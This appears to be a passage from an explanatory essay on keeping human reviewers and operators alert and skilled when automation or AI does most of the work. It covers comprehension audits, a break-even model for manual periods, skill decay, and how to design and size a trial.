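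Writing code by hand would take more time away from reviewing than other kinds of practice. To get written comments back to 39% of changes, reviewers would have to comment on 86% more of them, and writing code by hand leaves less time for that. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes a month at 15 minutes each, 25 hours in all. Writing five changes by hand, at three hours each, would add 15 hours, less the time someone would have spent getting the AI to write them. Checking five planted errors would add an hour and a quarter. Recording her own verdict on 20 changes before seeing the automated review, at five extra minutes each, would add an hour and 40 minutes. These times are invented, but writing a change nearly always takes longer than reading one. The quicker methods also give more relevant practice to a reviewer whose job is to catch errors.

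### Testing people without AI

Employers can also let people use AI for their work but assess them without it. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, three of which report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, sometimes at random, and call in the people responsible at short notice to explain its design, behaviour and results without AI doing the analysis or supplying the answers. If they failed, any release that depended on the work would be paused until they could show that they understood it.

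Audits need to be more numerous when failures are rarer. If people would fail on a quarter of contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if they would fail on one in 20, the same chance takes 90 audits. Audits might also affect work that nobody audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests.

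No company has piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for advanced AI that requires such evidence of understanding for development to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedding outside evaluators, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand. Regulators in other industries already test people this way, for example when they license nuclear operators. Among the schemes described here, only airport screening routinely measures whether people catch errors during the work itself.

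An audit would test whether reviewers understand a system, which is different from testing whether they catch errors. Someone who can explain how a change works may still have approved it without reading it closely, and a careful reviewer may catch a serious bug in a system whose overall design she couldn't describe. An employer worried about missed errors would therefore need to plant errors as well as run audits.

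## When is a manual period worth its cost?

A manual period takes some of a person's time and attention, but they may catch a failure they would otherwise have missed. Whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how often the automation fails and how much harm a miss does. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used the same kind of reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, how much harm those errors do, and how likely a failure is. A similar calculation can show when it is worth returning a task to manual control for a while. The one below is only an illustration, and several of its inputs are guesses.

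### A break-even calculation

Suppose the automation fails λ times an hour without detecting the failure itself, and each failure that the person also misses costs L on average. Just after a manual period, the person's chance of catching a failure is higher by Δ. That gain then fades, falling to about 37% of its starting size after τ hours. If the next manual period comes after T hours, the benefit of the first one is

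λLΔτ(1 − e^(−T/τ))

The benefit is the remaining gain at each moment, multiplied by λL and added up over T hours. The cost is the extra error and labour during the manual period, plus two transition costs, one when the task returns to the person and one when the software takes it back. The manual period is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the cost.

With τ = 1 hour, T = 2 hours and Δ = 0.3, which is roughly the gap between the groups just after the manual period in the 1996 experiment, the benefit is 0.3 × 1 × (1 − 0.135) × λL, or about 0.26λL. In the laboratory, software that caught 87.5% of malfunctions left people 12 an hour to catch, so the benefit is about 3.1L, or three fewer misses per manual period. With one failure in 100 hours, the benefit is about 0.0026L, so preventing one miss would take nearly 400 manual periods.

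The table shows how serious a miss must be to justify the manual period. It assumes that ten minutes of manual control takes five minutes' worth of attention from other work and that each transition takes another half-minute, about as long as Rowan detected extra effort after a switch.

| Failures that only the person can catch | Benefit of one manual period | Cost of a miss at which it breaks even |
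|---|---|---|
| 12 an hour | 3.1L | 2 minutes of work |
| 1 an hour | 0.26L | 23 minutes |
| 1 in 100 hours | 0.0026L | 39 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 0.000026L | 3,900 hours |

So the case for using manual periods to counter complacency weakens proportionally as the automation improves, unless a miss is very harmful. L is an average over all misses, and most do no harm because an alarm or a second pilot catches the problem later. L can therefore be below 3,900 hours of work even though an airliner accident does far more harm than that. Suppose an accident is as bad as losing 10 million hours of work. If one miss in 1,000 leads to an accident, L is 10,000 hours and the manual period is worthwhile. If one in 10,000 does, L is 1,000 hours and it isn't.

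### Misses during the manual period

The table includes only time, but people also make mistakes while they have the task. In the early experiments, people caught about 75% of malfunctions when they worked by hand and about 35% of the ones the software missed when it had the task. With 16 malfunctions in ten minutes, a person working by hand would miss four. If the software had kept monitoring the gauges, it would have missed two, and the person would have failed to catch 1.3 of those on average. The manual period therefore causes 2.7 extra misses and prevents 3.1 over the next two hours, a net reduction of only 0.4.

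The better the software, the weaker the case for a manual period. If the software catches 95% of malfunctions, the manual period causes about 3.5 extra misses and prevents 1.2. The two are equal when the software catches about 89%. Above that, ten minutes of unassisted monitoring does net harm however serious a miss is, because L multiplies both sides of the comparison.

Designers can avoid most of this harm by leaving the software running in the background and letting it correct anything the person hasn't caught within a few seconds. The only drawback of the manual period is then the extra labour, as in the table. But people who know about the backup might rely on it, and no experiment has shown that manual periods would still make them more alert.

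### How fast the gain fades

No experiment has measured τ. If the gain halved every hour, as in the earlier extrapolation from the 40-minute follow-up by Parasuraman and colleagues, τ would be about 1.4 hours. But complacency appeared after only about 20 minutes in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiments, so alertness could fade much faster.

With manual periods two hours apart, the benefit is 0.10λL if τ is 20 minutes and 0.54λL if it is ten hours, so a wrong guess about τ can change the result by a factor of about five. The value of τ matters more for deciding how often to schedule manual periods. If τ were 40 working hours, one manual period a week would bring a benefit of 7.6λL, nearly 30 times as much as in the first calculation for the same cost. Designers who found that τ was this long would need far fewer manual periods.

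Scheduling manual periods more often has diminishing returns. Suppose each one restores the full gain of 30 points but can't raise it further. With τ at one hour, four manual periods half an hour apart bring 0.47λL over two hours, compared with 0.26λL for a single period. The three extra periods add an average of about 0.07λL each.

The starting gain Δ may also differ with highly reliable automation. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) found that realistic levels of reliability severely impaired people's monitoring, which kept getting worse with experience. People who monitor that badly have more to regain, but they may also lose the gain sooner. Bailey didn't test manual periods, so the results can't show which effect is larger.

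### Practice for a total outage

An organisation may instead want people to be able to do the whole task if the software stops. The same formula applies, but λ now counts every malfunction while the software is down. If the software is 99% reliable and unavailable 1% of the time, people face about as many malfunctions during outages as the software misses while it is running. Assuming the gain from practice and the harm from a miss are the same in both cases, preparing for outages matters more than preventing complacency if the software is unavailable more often than it is wrong.

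Skill also lasts longer than alertness. Suppose monthly practice raises unaided detection by six percentage points, the size of the decline in the Polish colonoscopy study, and the gain fades with a time constant of 500 working hours. Over 160 hours of work, the benefit is about 8.2λL, more than 30 times the benefit of one manual period used to counter complacency. If the ten-minute manual period just breaks even, this benefit would justify about three hours of practice a month at the same λ and L. But nobody has shown that three hours a month would restore six points.

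Skill probably fades much faster in some tasks than in others. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) fits one mathematical model to declines in four fields, including the Polish result, and gets rates of skill loss that differ by a factor of about 25. That figure is only a rough guide, because the model uses a different timescale for each field and each rate was chosen to reproduce a decline that researchers had already observed.

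*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a company that chooses how much work to pass through a person when AI does it better. As failures become rarer, the company has less reason to preserve the person's ability to take over, but the person needs to do a larger share of the work to keep that ability. With the learning and skill-loss rates in one illustration, that share is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. These figures depend on the assumption that people learn little from AI that hardly ever fails.

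*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, by Gan and Gan (2026), explains why minimising average costs can lead to too little practice. In one of its simulations, an organisation uses an automated checker and bears the full cost of every error. With a weak checker, the organisation keeps its reviewers in practice. They and the checker together catch 86.8% of errors, and the reviewers alone catch 75.0% when the checker first goes down. With a strong checker, the organisation drops routine practice. Reviewers and checker together then catch 99.3% of errors, but the reviewers alone catch only 21.5% when the checker first goes down. The strong checker still leads to fewer misses over the long run (8.8% against 15.0%), so dropping routine practice is the right choice if only the average matters.

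A regulator might not accept 21.5% on the day of an outage, however rare outages are, and could set a minimum instead. Gan and Gan estimate that requiring reviewers to catch at least half of errors without the checker would raise the organisation's costs by about 15% with the strong checker and not at all with the weaker ones. The minimum has to allow for retraining time. If people lose 10% of their capability each month and new training starts to help only after four months, they must begin the outage with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the capability required.

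Some regulators already set minimum amounts of practice. US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their active status, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type in the past 90 days. But these rules set no standard for how well people must be able to detect faults unaided.

During an outage, reviewers can also compensate for lost skill by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, letting them wrongly flag 20% of sound items instead of 5% raises detection on the first day from 21.5% to 50.6%. If work is easy to postpone or recheck, accepting these extra false alarms may be less of a burden than years of regular practice.

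### What a convincing trial would need

The calculation against complacency depends on Δ and τ, and existing experiments provide only a rough value for the first. A trial that could settle whether manual periods are worthwhile would need:

- A control group that uses static automation throughout, with the same training and the same final test.
- Rare and realistic failures. A person who has to catch 12 an hour never gets used to software that works, so the trial should let people work for hours or days without a failure.
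- The first failure as the main outcome. Later ones are still worth recording, but people who have seen one expect more.
- Follow-up over weeks, to measure τ. A person can meet a first failure only once, so each delay between the manual period and the test needs its own groups of people.
- A group that sees the automation fail during training or planted tests but never takes over the task. If this group does as well as the one with manual periods, the cheaper method is enough.

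*Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence for using the first failure as the main outcome and for including a group that experiences failures but no manual periods. It pooled 26 studies, nearly all in simulators, in which pilots met an unexpected event, such as an aircraft on the runway or a wrong clearance from air traffic control. Pilots missed 48% of the first such events and 29% of later ones. A manual period that reduced misses by 19 percentage points would therefore do no better than one earlier surprise.

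Pilots missed 50% of first events outside the window and 23% of later ones, but they missed 41% of events on the instrument panel whether or not they had encountered one before. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect instrument faults from real flying. Seeing failures might therefore help little with automated gauges, but a trial would have to test this directly.

### How many people it would take

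If each person meets only one failure, the result for each person is simply caught or missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who catch the failure and p is the average of the two. If 52% of the control group catch it, as with the first events in Hooey and colleagues' data, the numbers are as follows.

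| Caught by the control group | Caught after manual periods | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 82% | 38 |
| 52% | 67% | 167 |
| 52% | 62% | 384 |

To detect a gain of 15 percentage points, this design needs about two and a half times as many people as one that gives everyone enough failures for a reliable score. Comparing manual periods with planted failures could take even more people. If 71% of people who had seen planted failures caught the test failure, compared with 81% of people who had manual periods, each group would need 286 people.

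Testing three groups (static automation, manual periods and planted failures) after an hour, a week and a month would require about 1,500 people to detect a 15-point gain over the control group at each delay. Most simulator studies of pilots are much smaller. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues note in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen* that even a well-designed one may involve only 8 to 10 pilots, too few to show how pilots respond to rare events. With two groups of five pilots, the difference between them would be statistically significant only if at least four more pilots caught the failure in one group than in the other.

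Researchers could use fewer participants if they also measured how often people check the instruments, since each person provides many glances but only one first failure. Wickens and colleagues similarly recommend modelling what leads to errors, such as lapses of attention, because errors are rare. But people can look straight at a fault without noticing it, so a trial that measured only glances could find a benefit even if the manual periods didn't prevent any missed faults.

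Testing 1,500 people would be easier if they were airline pilots, who could be tested in the simulator sessions they already attend. Because pilots talk to each other, the airline would have to use several different failures and ask each pilot afterwards whether they had heard about any of them beforehand.
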